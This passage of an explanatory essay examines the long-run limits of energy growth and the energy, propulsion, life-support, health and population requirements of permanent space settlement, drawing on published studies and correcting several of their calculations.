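These dates assume a constant growth rate, and the 15 percent column is the least realistic because it applies the growth rate of a small sector to all human energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith say that AI used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, although the chart behind their growth rate shows the capacity of data centres in general. World electricity use was 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. A 1.5 percent share of that is about 430 terawatt-hours, or 1.5 exajoules, one four-hundredth of all the energy people use. If AI's energy use alone grew by 15 percent a year from that level, it would reach each ceiling about 40 years later than the column shows.

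Nachtrieb and Smith expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. If other uses keep growing at 3 percent, this would happen closer to 2060. They list several factors that could slow AI's growth before then, including expensive electricity, more efficient computers and a shortage of human-written text to train on. Their model leaves these out and uses a fixed growth rate.

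Global energy use rose 1.3 percent in 2025, after averaging 1.4 percent growth a year over the previous decade, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. Electricity use grew faster, by about 3 percent in 2025, and the IEA expects it to grow 3.6 percent in 2026 and 3.8 percent in 2027. If total energy use kept growing at 1.4 percent a year, it would match the sunlight striking Earth in about 650 years and the Sun's total output in about 2,200.

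Assuming a constant growth rate has made past projections of energy use unreliable. In 1975, the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner assumed annual growth of 7 percent, which fitted the data he had, as Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis note. Fifty years at that rate would have multiplied energy use about thirtyfold. At 2.1 percent, the average Nachtrieb and Smith give for 1964 to 2024, it would have grown less than threefold.

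Many things that grow exponentially at first, such as a colony of bacteria in a dish, later level off along an S-shaped curve, called logistic growth. In the standard equation, the growth rate at any moment is

r × (1 − D / M)

where *D* is present energy use and *M* is the level at which growth stops. While *D* is small compared with *M*, the curve looks almost exactly exponential, so early data reveal very little about *M*. If *M* is well below the physical ceiling, energy use never reaches the ceiling at all. The formula t = k/r can show that exponential growth must stop by a certain date, but it can't show how much sooner it will stop.

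Economic growth need not stop when energy use stops growing. The IEA's *Stepping up the pace of change?* describes a scenario, based on policies that governments have adopted or put forward, in which the energy delivered to users grows by 1 percent a year until 2035 and efficiency improves by 2.2 percent a year. These rates imply economic growth of about 3 percent a year. The IEA's main scenarios changed little the following year, despite a severe energy crisis, according to Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*.

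Efficiency can't improve at that pace forever either. After a thousand years at 2.2 percent a year, each unit of output would need several billion times less energy than today. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for computing, and moving or heating things also takes some minimum energy. But the value people place on something doesn't have to depend on how much energy it uses, since a better song takes no more power to play than a worse one.

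Haqq-Misra and colleagues did not assume a single growth rate. They started with 5,760 combinations of political, economic, social and technological conditions, removed the self-contradictory ones, merged similar ones, and ended up with ten scenarios for the next 1,000 years. By the end, energy use is stable in five scenarios, repeatedly rises and collapses in one, and is still growing in four, at 0.12 to 0.98 percent a year. Nine scenarios end with energy use between one-twentieth and about 30 times today's level. The tenth, in which artificial intelligences spread through the solar system and leave Earth to people, is the only one that uses more power than Earth receives from sunlight.

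Haqq-Misra and colleagues give no probabilities for these scenarios, so five stable futures out of ten do not mean a 50 percent chance of stability. They calculate each scenario's energy use by multiplying its population by 75 gigajoules per person per year, close to today's world average, so energy use can grow only if the population does. If people a thousand years from now each use ten times as much energy as people do today, every total will be too low by a factor of ten.

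## Energy for travelling between planets and for living on the outer ones

Moving people and industry off Earth would stop their waste heat from warming it, but settlers would need energy for the journey and for as long as they lived at their destination. The farther from the Sun they settled, the less sunlight they would have for energy.

### Delta-v and the rocket equation

A rocket speeds up by throwing part of its own mass backwards. If a ship of mass *M* throws out a small mass *m* at speed *v*, conservation of momentum means that the ship gains a speed of *v* × *m*/*M*. The last kilogram of propellant adds more speed than the first, because by then the ship is lighter. Adding up all the steps gives the rocket equation:

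delta-v = v ln(M₀ / M₁)

M₀ is the ship's mass with full tanks, M₁ is its mass with empty tanks (its dry mass), and delta-v is the total change in speed it can make. Slowing down uses delta-v just as speeding up does. The physicist Tom Murphy, who doubts that people will ever settle space, derives the equation this way in *Stranded Resources* (2011), a post on his blog Do the Math.

The propellant a ship needs rises exponentially with delta-v, so a higher exhaust speed greatly reduces the amount needed. A ship that burns hydrogen and oxygen needs about nine times its dry mass in propellant to change its speed by 10 km/s.

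| Engine | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Tonnes of propellant per tonne of dry mass, for 10 km/s | Energy spent per tonne of dry mass (gigajoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane and oxygen | 3 | 27 | 122 |
| Hydrogen and oxygen | 4.4 | 8.7 | 84 |
| Nuclear thermal | 9 | 2.0 | 83 |
| Electric, with xenon | 30 | 0.4 | 178 |

A nuclear thermal rocket heats hydrogen in a reactor. An electric thruster accelerates charged gas, using power from solar panels or a reactor. Both save propellant, but a very fast exhaust takes more energy. A tonne moving at 10 km/s has 50 gigajoules of kinetic energy, and the rest of the energy in the last column goes into the exhaust. Murphy calculates that the ship can receive at most 65 percent of the total energy, when its full mass is 4.9 times its dry mass. An electric ship must also carry its power plant, and its thrust is so weak that it has to run its engines for months.

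### The slow route

The simplest economical route to another planet is half an ellipse that touches Earth's orbit at one end and the planet's orbit at the other. It needs one burn to leave Earth's orbit and another to match the planet's speed on arrival. Engineers call it a Hohmann transfer. The trip takes half the period of the ellipse, which for a planet *R* times as far from the Sun as Earth is

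½ × ((1 + R) / 2)^(3/2) years

A NASA student exercise uses this formula to get 0.709 years, or eight and a half months, for Mars. The other times below use the planetary distances in TU Delft's lecture slides *AE2104 Flight and Orbital Mechanics*.

| Planet | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Travel time (years) | Delta-v to leave Earth's orbit (km/s) | Delta-v to match the planet (km/s) | Total (km/s) |
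|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 1.52 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 2.7 | 8.8 | 5.6 | 14.4 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 6.0 | 10.3 | 5.4 | 15.7 |
| Neptune | 30.07 | 30.6 | 11.7 | 4.1 | 15.7 |

Going to Neptune takes no more delta-v than going to Saturn, but it takes five times as long.

These totals leave out the gravity of the planets themselves. A ship must also escape from Earth, and it is tempting to add the escape speed to the figures in the table. Hop's Blog's *The most common delta V error* (2014) explains why this is wrong. Close to a planet, the two speeds combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

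speed needed = √(escape speed² + speed left over after escape²)

Escaping Earth takes about 11 km/s, and a ship bound for Mars must still be moving at 3 km/s after it escapes. A single burn near Earth has to bring the ship to 11.4 km/s, which is less than the 14 km/s sum of those two speeds. In low orbit the ship already moves at 7.7 km/s, so the departure burn adds about 3.6 km/s for Mars and only 8.2 km/s for Neptune.

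A spacecraft can also save some propellant by passing close to a planet. NASA describes how Voyager 2 gained momentum from Jupiter and repeated the manoeuvre at Saturn and Uranus. It reached Neptune in 12 years, but it flew past, and settlers would have to brake.

### Reaching the outer planets in two years

A crew could not safely spend decades in transit, mainly because of cosmic rays. In *Human Missions Throughout the Outer Solar System*, McNutt, Horsewood and Fiehler (2010) limit each expedition to about five years, with two years each way and one at the destination. They calculate what a ship with a nuclear reactor and electric thrusters would need for the outward leg if it left Earth at just escape speed.

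| Destination | Trip (years) | Delta-v (km/s) | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Electric power (megawatts) | Starting mass (tonnes) | Dry mass per kilowatt (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 1.8 | 27.9 | 18 | 100 | 20,000 | 41 |
| Saturn | 2.0 | 55.6 | 35 | 100 | 6,000 | 12 |
| Uranus | 1.8 | 134.7 | 85 | 200 | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| Neptune | 1.9 | 197.5 | 124 | 200 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Pluto | 2.1 | 304.8 | 192 | 450 | 1,000 | 0.45 |

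The fast trip to Neptune needs nearly 13 times the delta-v of the slow one. The ships for the farther planets are lighter only because the calculation assumes much lighter machinery. The whole Neptune ship, including its reactor, would weigh 1 kilogram per kilowatt of power when empty, compared with about 3,800 kilograms per kilowatt for the International Space Station. McNutt and colleagues note that engineers have studied nuclear-electric ships for decades but have never flown one, and that at these power levels the radiators that shed waste heat begin to account for most of the mass.

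They estimate that five expeditions, one to each destination, would cost about 4 trillion dollars in 2007 money, or one and a half times what the United States spent on the Second World War. They scaled this figure up from the 100 billion dollars that the Apollo Moon programme cost, rather than making an engineering estimate. For each destination, they multiplied Apollo's cost by the square root of the ratio of the destination's distance to the Moon's. They then cut the total by 90 percent to allow for learning; without that cut it would be 42 trillion. Launches are a small part of the total. They guess that it would cost 50 billion dollars to develop a rocket that lifts 1,000 tonnes, and 30 billion to fly it 30 times.

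Readers of the website Centauri Dreams raised two good objections. One suggested first building an industry that uses asteroid material, so that crews would not have to bring everything from Earth. Another pointed out that 4 trillion dollars would pay for thousands of robotic missions. The study is better evidence about the engines needed for fast travel than about the cost of settlement, since settlers who never return need only a one-way trip.

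### Travel compared with upkeep

How the energy for that one trip compares with the energy for living afterwards depends on three numbers: mass per person, speed, and power use. Suppose each settler needs 100 tonnes of ship, housing and equipment, moving at 10 km/s. The kinetic energy is

½ × 100,000 kg × (10,000 m/s)² = 5 × 10¹² joules

If the settler then lives on 10 kilowatts, roughly what an average American now uses for all purposes, upkeep takes 3.2 × 10¹¹ joules a year. After 16 years, upkeep has used more energy than the trip. For ten billion people, the trips would take 5 × 10²² joules, or about 80 years of present world energy use. Their upkeep each year would take five times the energy the world now uses in a year.

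Mass per person is the most uncertain of the three inputs. The International Space Station weighs 70 tonnes for each of its six crew members, while a station designed for the Martian north pole would weigh 9 tonnes per person. A rotating colony for 10,000 people, which NASA studied in the 1970s, would weigh 1,060 tonnes per person, including 990 tonnes of radiation shielding made from lunar soil.

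| Mass per person (tonnes) | Speed (km/s) | Power per person (kilowatts) | Years until upkeep overtakes the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 160 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 (world average now) | 66 |
| 100 | 10 | 160 (space station, supplied from Earth) | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 140 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 1,600 |

The space station figure comes from Murphy's fuel-use estimate in Do the Math's *2025*. The rockets that supply a crew of seven burn about 2.25 tonnes of kerosene a day, or 160 kilowatts per person. Settlers who had to import their food, water and spare parts would need far more than 10 kilowatts.

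After a slow trip, upkeep almost always uses more energy than the trip did within a lifetime or two. For a settlement meant to last thousands of years, the power supply therefore matters more than the energy of getting there. This doesn't hold for fast travel, because the energy of the trip grows with the square of the speed. McNutt and colleagues' Neptune ship would run at 200 megawatts for 1.2 years. If it carried six people, each person's share of that energy would supply 10 kilowatts for 4,000 years.

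The kinetic energy is also only a minimum, and real launches need far more. Launching a tonne from the ground with hydrogen and oxygen, so that it is still moving at 10 km/s after escaping Earth's gravity, takes about eight times as much energy. This raises the first row of the table from 16 years to 130. Manufacturing adds to the total, since smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 50 gigajoules of electricity, as much as the tonne's kinetic energy at 10 km/s. The totals also leave out repairs, failures and the industry that makes spare parts.

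Energy is also a poor guide to cost. Murphy puts the cost of running the space station at over a million dollars per person per day, of which the kerosene in the supply rockets accounts for a few hundred dollars. An energy calculation leaves out the hardware and the people who build and operate it, which make up most of the cost.

### Power at the destination

Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun. In orbit near Earth, each square metre facing the Sun receives 1,370 watts. The figures in the table are for collectors in space that are never in shadow and turn 20 percent of the light into electricity.

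| Distance of | Sunlight (watts per square metre) | Collector area for 10 kilowatts (square metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1,370 | 36 |
| Mars | 590 | 85 |
| Jupiter | 51 | 990 |
| Saturn | 15 | 3,300 |
| Neptune | 1.5 | 33,000 |

At Neptune, each person would need a solar collector larger than four football pitches. The collector could be fairly light, because thin-film mirrors could focus the light onto a small area of solar cells. Plastic film 0.025 millimetres thick weighs about 35 grams per square metre, so each person's mirror would weigh a little over a tonne, not counting the frame and steering.

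Little sunlight reaches the ground on Titan, Saturn's largest moon. Hendrix and Yung (2017), in *Energy Options for Future Humans on Titan*, consider it the best place for a settlement beyond Earth because its thick atmosphere blocks radiation, but the atmosphere also blocks about 90 percent of the sunlight. *Updated View on Titan's Habitability* (2026) gives the same percentage and puts sunlight at the surface at about a thousandth of Earth's.

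Hendrix and Yung calculate that solar panels covering a tenth of Titan could supply a population the size of the United States, assuming the panels are 10 percent efficient and in sunlight a third of the time. But their figure for demand, 1.4 × 10¹⁹ joules a year, covers only American electricity use. Supplying all the energy Americans use would take panels over most of the moon. If each person used 10 kilowatts, panels covering the whole of Titan would support about 400 million people.

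Titan also has lakes and seas of methane, but no free oxygen to burn it in. Burning a mole of methane yields 802 kilojoules, while splitting water to get the oxygen takes 967. Settlers could use methane and oxygen to store energy from a reactor, but they would lose some on every cycle. A better source of energy is the reaction of acetylene with hydrogen, both present in the atmosphere, which yields 376 kilojoules per mole of acetylene. A person using 10 kilowatts would need at least 60 kilograms of acetylene a day. The reaction would have to run in a heated plant, because at Titan's temperature of 94 kelvin a reaction that takes microseconds on Earth can take years.

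The other local sources are small. Running liquid methane 145 metres downhill through a turbine would produce about 9 megawatts, enough for 900 people, but engineers might have to cut a channel because the seas lie in low ground. A wind turbine 90 metres across would yield at most 3 kilowatts at the surface. Hendrix and Yung suggest hanging turbines from balloons 40 kilometres up, where the wind blows at 20 metres a second, and expect hundreds of megawatts. Their formula gives 25 megawatts for one 90-metre turbine at that speed, calculated with the air density at the surface, so generating hundreds of megawatts would take many balloons.

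Nuclear fuel is so concentrated that settlers could bring it with them. Splitting a kilogram of uranium completely releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules. If a third of that heat became electricity, roughly a kilogram would supply one person with 10 kilowatts for 80 years. A settlement that used up its imported fuel would have to find more, and Titan's radioactive rock probably lies under hundreds of kilometres of ice and water.

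Fusion would remove that dependence, because ice contains deuterium, which can serve as fuel, and is common in the outer solar system. Nachtrieb and Smith count 33 grams of deuterium in each cubic metre of seawater. Fusing all of it would release 1.1 × 10¹³ joules, enough to meet one person's energy needs for 36 years. If ice on the outer moons contains as much deuterium, fuel would not limit settlement there for a very long time. But nobody has built a working fusion power station, and one would still need large radiators.

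Helium-3, another fusion fuel, is often cited as a reason to mine the Moon. ABC-CLIO's *Space Is an Untapped Resource* argues generally for using materials found in space, and ABC-CLIO adds that 25 tons of helium-3 could power the United States for a year, though this again covers only electricity. Murphy gives its concentration in lunar soil as 10 parts per billion, so obtaining 25 tonnes would mean processing 2.5 billion tonnes of soil, which contains less energy per gram than coal.

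### Remaking a planet or building a habitat

Settlers could live in sealed buildings or try terraforming, which means giving a planet air and temperatures like Earth's. In *Interstellar Comparisons*, Crowl (2016) estimates the energy terraforming would take. His plan for Mars is to melt rock to release oxygen, bring nitrogen from Neptune's moon Triton, and use mirrors to keep the planet warm.

| World | Energy needed once (yottajoules, 10²⁴ joules) | Power needed continuously (petawatts, 10¹⁵ watts) |
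|---|---|---|
| Mars | 20 | 50 |
| Europa, a moon of Jupiter | 8 for oxygen from its ice, 6 for nitrogen | 10 |
| Earth's Moon, with shallow seas | 27 | none for warmth |
| Venus, by removing its carbon dioxide | 25,600 | not given |

Crowl's energy figure for Mars is too low on his own assumptions. He needs 775 trillion tonnes of oxygen at 30 megajoules per kilogram, which is 23 yottajoules, not 10. Adding the nitrogen brings the total to about 33 yottajoules, or 50,000 years of present world energy use. The 50 petawatts for the mirrors, however, is too high, because it is all the sunlight Mars would receive at Earth's distance. Mars already gets 21 petawatts, so the mirrors would have to add only about 29. For Venus, Crowl prefers a sunshade that would freeze the carbon dioxide onto the ground.

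Murphy considers remaking the Martian atmosphere unrealistic. In Do the Math's *Why Not Space?* (2011), he points out that people are struggling to undo a 0.01 percent change in Earth's atmosphere, with every resource at hand, whereas almost all of Mars's atmosphere would have to change. A reader replied that climate change shows people can alter an atmosphere, and that they mainly lack political agreement. The reply is partly right, but making Martian air would consume energy, whereas burning fuel on Earth releases it.

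In the 1970s the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed living instead in large rotating habitats in open space, where spin would take the place of gravity. The Space Review's *What future for intelligent life in space?* (2011) argues that planets are a wasteful use of material, because nearly all of their mass lies uselessly beneath the surface. Mars has 4.45 trillion tonnes for each square kilometre of ground. Island One, O'Neill's design for 10,000 people, needs 3.2 million tonnes per square kilometre, about a millionth as much. It would weigh 350 tonnes per person, a third of NASA's figure for a colony of the same population, so the mass of such habitats is uncertain by at least a factor of three.

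The saving in energy is much smaller than the saving in mass. Leaving the Moon takes about 1/22 as much energy as leaving Earth, so lifting 350 tonnes of lunar material would take 10¹² joules per person. Smelting the 50 tonnes that are not shielding would take another 2.5 × 10¹² joules, if they need as much energy per tonne as aluminium. Terraforming Mars for ten billion people would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ joules per person, roughly a thousand times as much as the habitat. Most of that difference arises because each person on Mars would have more than a hundred times as much ground. Per square metre, the habitat needs about a seventh of the energy.

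A stronger practical advantage of habitats is that people could build one, learn from it and then build another, whereas a half-terraformed Mars would still have no breathable air. We can't tell from energy calculations whether anyone can keep a sealed habitat working for generations.

### Can space relieve limits on Earth?

Murphy's main argument is that hopes of expanding into space distract people from limits that growth will meet on Earth much sooner. He was still making it in *The Fantasy of Space Colonization* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Great Simplification. He also uses calculations to argue that the solar system's resources are plentiful but out of practical reach.

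Jupiter has vast amounts of methane, but collecting it would take more energy than burning it would release. A ship that skimmed the planet's clouds would have to move at 42 km/s, and bringing a kilogram of gas up to that speed takes 885 megajoules, while burning a kilogram of methane yields 54. Deuterium would yield far more energy than collecting it takes, since fusing a kilogram releases several hundred thousand times more than 885 megajoules. A tanker carrying methane and oxygen from Titan to the inner solar system would burn so much of its cargo that it would arrive about 0.1 percent full.

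The blogger Hop David objected that some of Murphy's figures were too pessimistic. Murphy had estimated the delta-v from Earth's surface to the surface of Mars at about 20 km/s, but he had added speeds that should be combined as squares and had left out aerobraking, in which a ship slows down by passing through a planet's upper atmosphere. Hop David's estimate is 14 or 15 km/s, which cuts the propellant by about two thirds. Murphy accepted the more careful method but called 15 km/s "still frikin' hard". Aerobraking at Earth would also help the Titan tanker, but the tanker would still arrive only about 3 percent full.

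The disagreement over asteroids is larger. Murphy considered a metal cube one kilometre across that needed a velocity change of 5 km/s, and found that the chemical fuel would weigh twice as much as the asteroid. David cited a study that found small asteroids needing less than 0.2 km/s to reach an orbit around the Moon. With an electric thruster, one kilogram of xenon could move 150 kilograms of rock. Both calculations are right for the asteroids they consider. David's example shows that some material is within reach, but not that it would be cheap enough to sell on Earth. He expects people to mine the sea floor first.

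Many supporters of settlement don't want to ship much to Earth. In *Colonies in Space*, Heppenheimer (1977) wrote that the idea of limits to growth assumes that every major human activity must stay on Earth's surface and that humanity has only Earth's resources. O'Neill's followers rejected both assumptions. Asteroids would supply people who lived near them, and *Space Prospecting* argues that the Moon could supply most of what industry in space needs with less effort. Murphy's calculations do little to weaken this plan, because settlers would live near the material that is too hard to bring to Earth.

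But the plan also does little for people who stay behind. The world's population grows by about 70 million a year, and keeping the number on Earth from rising would mean sending that many people away each year. With 100 tonnes each at 10 km/s, this would take at least 350 exajoules a year, over half the energy people now use. On this narrower point, Murphy's argument holds even if every engine is perfectly efficient.

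*Space Exploration vs. Colonization*, a chapter of the textbook *Energy and Human Ambitions on a Finite Planet* (2021), argues that under exponential growth, a second planet would postpone running out of living space by only one doubling time. Habitats made from asteroids could offer far more room than one planet. The Space Review cites an estimate that the main asteroid belt could support ten million billion people, about a million times today's population. According to the same publication, growth there is expected to reach its limits after centuries or millennia. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, which would take about 1,400 years at 1 percent growth a year.

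## What tests of living in space show about permanent settlement

A permanent settlement needs more than energy. To be self-sustaining, it must replace its people, parts and supplies faster than it loses them, without help from Earth. Nobody has tested all of this together. People have lived in sealed buildings for up to two years at a time and in orbit for up to 437 days at a time, always with Earth's supplies and hospitals within reach.

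### Replacing what wears out

Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, turns this definition into balances that a settlement has to meet. The stock of any essential material, such as water or a medicine, grows through local production and imports and shrinks through losses. An independent settlement has no imports, so local production has to keep every stock above its minimum. For equipment, the balance is

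yearly change in equipment = P − δK

where *P* is the new equipment brought into use each year, *K* is the equipment already in use, and δ is the share of it that wears out beyond repair each year. If *P* stays constant, *K* can never exceed *P*/δ, however long the factories run.

Turyshev gives the example of a settlement of 1,000 people that needs 30 tonnes of equipment per person, or 30,000 tonnes in total, but starts with 3,000. About 5 percent of the equipment wears out every year.

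| New equipment (tonnes a year) | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | levels off near 19,900 tonnes |
| 1,510 | creeps towards 30,000 tonnes without reaching it |
| 3,000 | reaches 30,000 tonnes after 13 years |

The estimate of 13 years is based on an assumed wear rate. Depending on how long the equipment lasts, the figure could be anywhere from 11 to 60 years.

Cargo is a bigger problem than passengers. If immigration built a city of a million people over a century, with all its equipment coming from Earth, the city would need 100 passenger flights of 100 people each and 18,100 cargo landings of 100 tonnes each in the final year. Most of that cargo would replace things that had worn out.

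Local factories can cut these deliveries, but they need imports of their own. In another of Turyshev's examples, a plant that makes 100 tonnes of goods a year reduces ten years of deliveries from 1,000 tonnes to 419. Even at full output, it needs 16 tonnes of materials and support from Earth each year. Some imports spoil. Of 91 medicines on the International Space Station with shelf-life records, 54 last three years or less. Ships can leave for Mars only about every 26 months, so a settlement that missed one delivery would go about 52 months between arrivals.

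### Sealed habitats

| Habitat | Place and date | People inside | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3 | Siberia, 1972–73 | 3 | 180 days |
| Biosphere 2 | Arizona, 1991–93 | 8 | 2 years |
| Controlled Ecological Life Support System | Shenzhen, 2016 | 4 | 180 days |
| Lunar Palace | Beijing, 2017–18 | 4 at a time | 370 days |

BIOS-3 was a steel chamber of 315 cubic metres. Crops and algae renewed its air and nearly all its water, and supplied about half the crew's food. The rest, including meat, came from outside.

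Biosphere 2 enclosed a farm, a small rainforest and a small ocean under 1.27 hectares of glass. In sixteen months its oxygen fell from 21 percent of the air to about 14 percent, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were using oxygen faster than the plants made it. The bare concrete absorbed much of the carbon dioxide the microbes gave off, so the plants could not turn it back into oxygen. The crew grew about four fifths of their food and lost around 16 percent of their body weight.

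The Chinese habitats used much less space and controlled it more closely. The Lunar Palace had 160 square metres of floor. According to *Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support*, two groups of four volunteers took turns inside, for 60, 200 and 110 days. *Positive mood-related gut microbiota in a long-term closed environment* reports that they grew more than 35 kinds of crops. Most medical results for the crew of the final phase were normal before and after their stay.

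In an earlier 105-day run in the same building, the crops had little spare capacity to absorb carbon dioxide. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* reports that 69 square metres of crops could keep up with the carbon dioxide from one man and two women, but not from three men. According to *Physiological Acclimatization of the Liver to 180-Day Isolation*, the operators in Shenzhen used an option that settlers on Mars would lack, ventilating the cabins whenever oxygen fell below 19 percent or carbon dioxide became too scarce for the crops.

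These tests are good evidence that a small, closely managed habitat can renew its air and water for a year and grow much of its food, but weak evidence about how one would perform over decades. Even the Lunar Palace run lasted less than a quarter of the 52-month gap between deliveries that one missed shipment to Mars would create. Some problems also develop too slowly for a short test to reveal. Turyshev calculates that if a contaminant enters a ten-cubic-metre water supply at one milligram a day and nothing removes it, it will reach 10 micrograms per litre in 100 days and keep rising, even if the system recovers all the water. All four habitats also relied on outside industry for electricity and spare parts, and none housed children.

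### Bones, eyes and blood

Successive crews have kept the International Space Station occupied since November 2000, but each astronaut usually stays for about six months. Of 17 astronauts whose results Turyshev cites, nine had not regained full shin-bone density a year after landing. In a group of 11, the eyeballs were on average 0.08 millimetres shorter after about six months in orbit and still 0.05 millimetres shorter a year after the flight. In another group of 11, six people had blood that stood still or flowed backwards in a neck vein after about 50 days, and one person had a clot.

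The studies covered small groups of astronauts, all of them healthy adults who exercised in orbit. The astronauts were also weightless, whereas Mars has 38 percent of Earth's gravity and the Moon 17 percent. The only people who have lived in such partial gravity are the twelve Apollo astronauts who landed on the Moon, and none of them stayed much longer than three days. The evidence on longer exposure to partial gravity comes from mice kept in centrifuges aboard the space station.

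| Gravity (Earth = 1) | Result in mice |
|---|---|
| 0.17 (the Moon) | A calf muscle kept its mass but its fibres changed type. Thigh bones had 28 to 30 percent less spongy bone than those of mice on Earth after 25 or 26 days |
| 0.33 | Muscles partly protected |
| 0.38 (Mars) | No direct test |
| 0.67 | Muscle function and fibre type preserved |

Gravity on Mars is much closer to the level that gave mice partial protection than to the level that preserved their muscle. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that people would waste away there, because mice are a rough guide to human bodies and the experiments measured only some functions.

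Settlers could avoid low gravity by living in a rotating habitat. A habitat that spins twice a minute would need a radius of 224 metres to match Earth's gravity. Two cabins joined by long cables would work in place of a full ring. Four pilots once spent 12 days in a room on Earth that turned ten times a minute, but nobody has lived in a rotating habitat in space.

### Radiation

The space station orbits inside Earth's magnetic field, which deflects much of the radiation that travellers to Mars would meet. A detector on the Curiosity rover measured that radiation during the flight to Mars and on the surface. Doses are measured in millisieverts, a unit that accounts for how much harm the radiation does to living tissue.

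| Place | Millisieverts per year |
|---|---|
| Earth, average natural background | about 2.4 |
| In a spacecraft on the way to Mars | 670 |
| Surface of Mars, in the open | 232 |
| Mars, under 0.28 tonnes of soil per square metre | 295 |
| Mars, under 2.8 tonnes | 81 |
| Mars, under 5.6 tonnes | 15 |
| Mars, under 8.4 tonnes | 2.9 |

The figures for radiation under soil come from a computer model matched to the rover's measurements. A thin layer of soil increases the radiation dose because cosmic rays knock more particles out of it.

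A return trip to Mars, with 360 days in space and 500 on the surface, would expose an astronaut to about 980 millisieverts of radiation. NASA's career limit for astronauts is 600, although the limit uses a slightly different measure. By the usual rule of thumb, 1,000 millisieverts adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying from cancer. That rule is uncertain here because it comes mainly from studies of atomic bomb survivors, who received a different kind of radiation in a single burst.

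Settlers on Mars could reduce their exposure to radiation by covering their buildings with soil. Turyshev calculates that 1,000 residents would need 157,000 tonnes of it over their homes and workplaces to bring the dose down to 10 millisieverts a year. Machines that moved 100 tonnes a day would finish in a little over four years. Even with the thickest cover Turyshev lists, residents could spend only about 270 hours a year outside. Radiation is the health risk that engineering can most clearly reduce, but settlers would have to live mostly indoors.

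### Pregnancy and childhood

There are no human data on pregnancy, birth or childhood at low gravity, and no mammal has gone from conception to birth in space. A systematic review that Turyshev cites found sixteen studies of human reproductive health in space or in simulated conditions, most of them about hormones, menstruation or sperm.

Animal experiments have tested separate parts of reproduction in space. Freeze-dried mouse sperm stored on the space station for up to five years and ten months produced young after fertilisation on Earth. Two-cell mouse embryos developed in orbit to the stage just before they would attach to the womb. Rats have spent part of a pregnancy in space and given birth on the ground.

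Female mice that spent 42 days in space could still become pregnant after they returned, but their daughters had fewer litters, and signs of reduced fertility persisted in the granddaughters. Weightlessness, radiation or the stress of launch and landing could each have caused this, and the experiment can't show which did. If the effect is real, researchers would have to follow the offspring beyond the first healthy litter to detect it.

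Turyshev proposes breeding animals through complete life cycles at six levels of gravity. Showing that two groups differ by no more than half a standard deviation, a fairly loose criterion, requires at least 69 independent animals per group. Testing both sexes at all six levels would therefore take at least 828 animals, plus more to allow for losses and similarities within litters. Human evidence would take longer to gather, and the children could not consent. Even 300 healthy births in a row would show only that the true rate of serious problems was probably below 1 percent.

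### How many people a settlement needs

Published figures for the smallest viable group range from 22 people to 44,000, largely because researchers asked different questions. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (Arguello et al., 2023) simulated a mining base that received deliveries from Earth and found that 22 people could keep it going for 28 years. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) calculated that 110 people could share all the work of survival.

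Two other studies estimate how many people a voyage between stars would need to limit inbreeding. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space journey towards Proxima Centauri b*, found that 98 people would be enough for a 6,300-year voyage if someone controlled who had children together. Smith (2014), in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*, recommended 14,000 to 44,000 people for a voyage of only five generations, to allow a large safety margin.

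The genetics follows a simple formula. In a closed population, the average inbreeding after *G* generations is

F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2N))^G

where *N* is the effective population, which counts only people who have children and is smaller still when some have many more than others. The child of first cousins has an *F* of 6.25 percent. To stay below 5 percent for 40 generations, about a thousand years, a settlement needs an effective population of 390. For 1 percent, it needs 1,990. A group of 110 would reach 17 percent even if everyone contributed equally, which lies between the child of half-siblings and the child of full siblings. Newcomers or a bank of frozen sperm and eggs would reduce the problem, so genetics alone does not demand a large founding population.

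A settlement probably needs more people to cover all the necessary skills than to maintain genetic diversity. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes nearly five workers, so a settlement of 110 could fill at most 22 such posts, even if every resident worked. A settlement of 1,000 would need about 13 births a year on average to keep its population steady, so it would also need midwives, paediatricians and teachers.

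The number of people needed to make everything a modern settlement uses is far less certain. The novelist Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that maintaining today's technology takes between 100 million and a billion people. Philip Metzger and colleagues argued in 2013 that robots could replace most of them. They proposed landing under 8 tonnes of machines on the Moon, including eight 3D printers. These machines would build better ones over six generations. The first set would make 24.5 tonnes of parts a year. Turyshev recalculated that output assuming slower printers, less sunlight and a fifth of the parts failing inspection, and got 2.2 tonnes a year.

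The eleven-fold gap comes entirely from assumptions about performance, and no one has run such a factory in space. Better robots and AI could greatly reduce the number of people needed, but the settlement would still have to make chips, bearings, catalysts and medicines locally or depend on Earth for them.

### The sceptics' case and the reply

The biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith were enthusiastic about space settlement when they began *A City on Mars* (2023), but became sceptical while writing it. They argue that nobody knows whether people can have healthy children off Earth, that research on sealed habitats has been far too limited, and that Mars would be a poor refuge because even an Earth ruined by climate change or nuclear war would be easier to live on. They also expect disputes over territory, which existing space law leaves unclear, and think a rush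 to settle could make war more likely. They advise spending decades on biology, habitats and law, then sending a large group at once.

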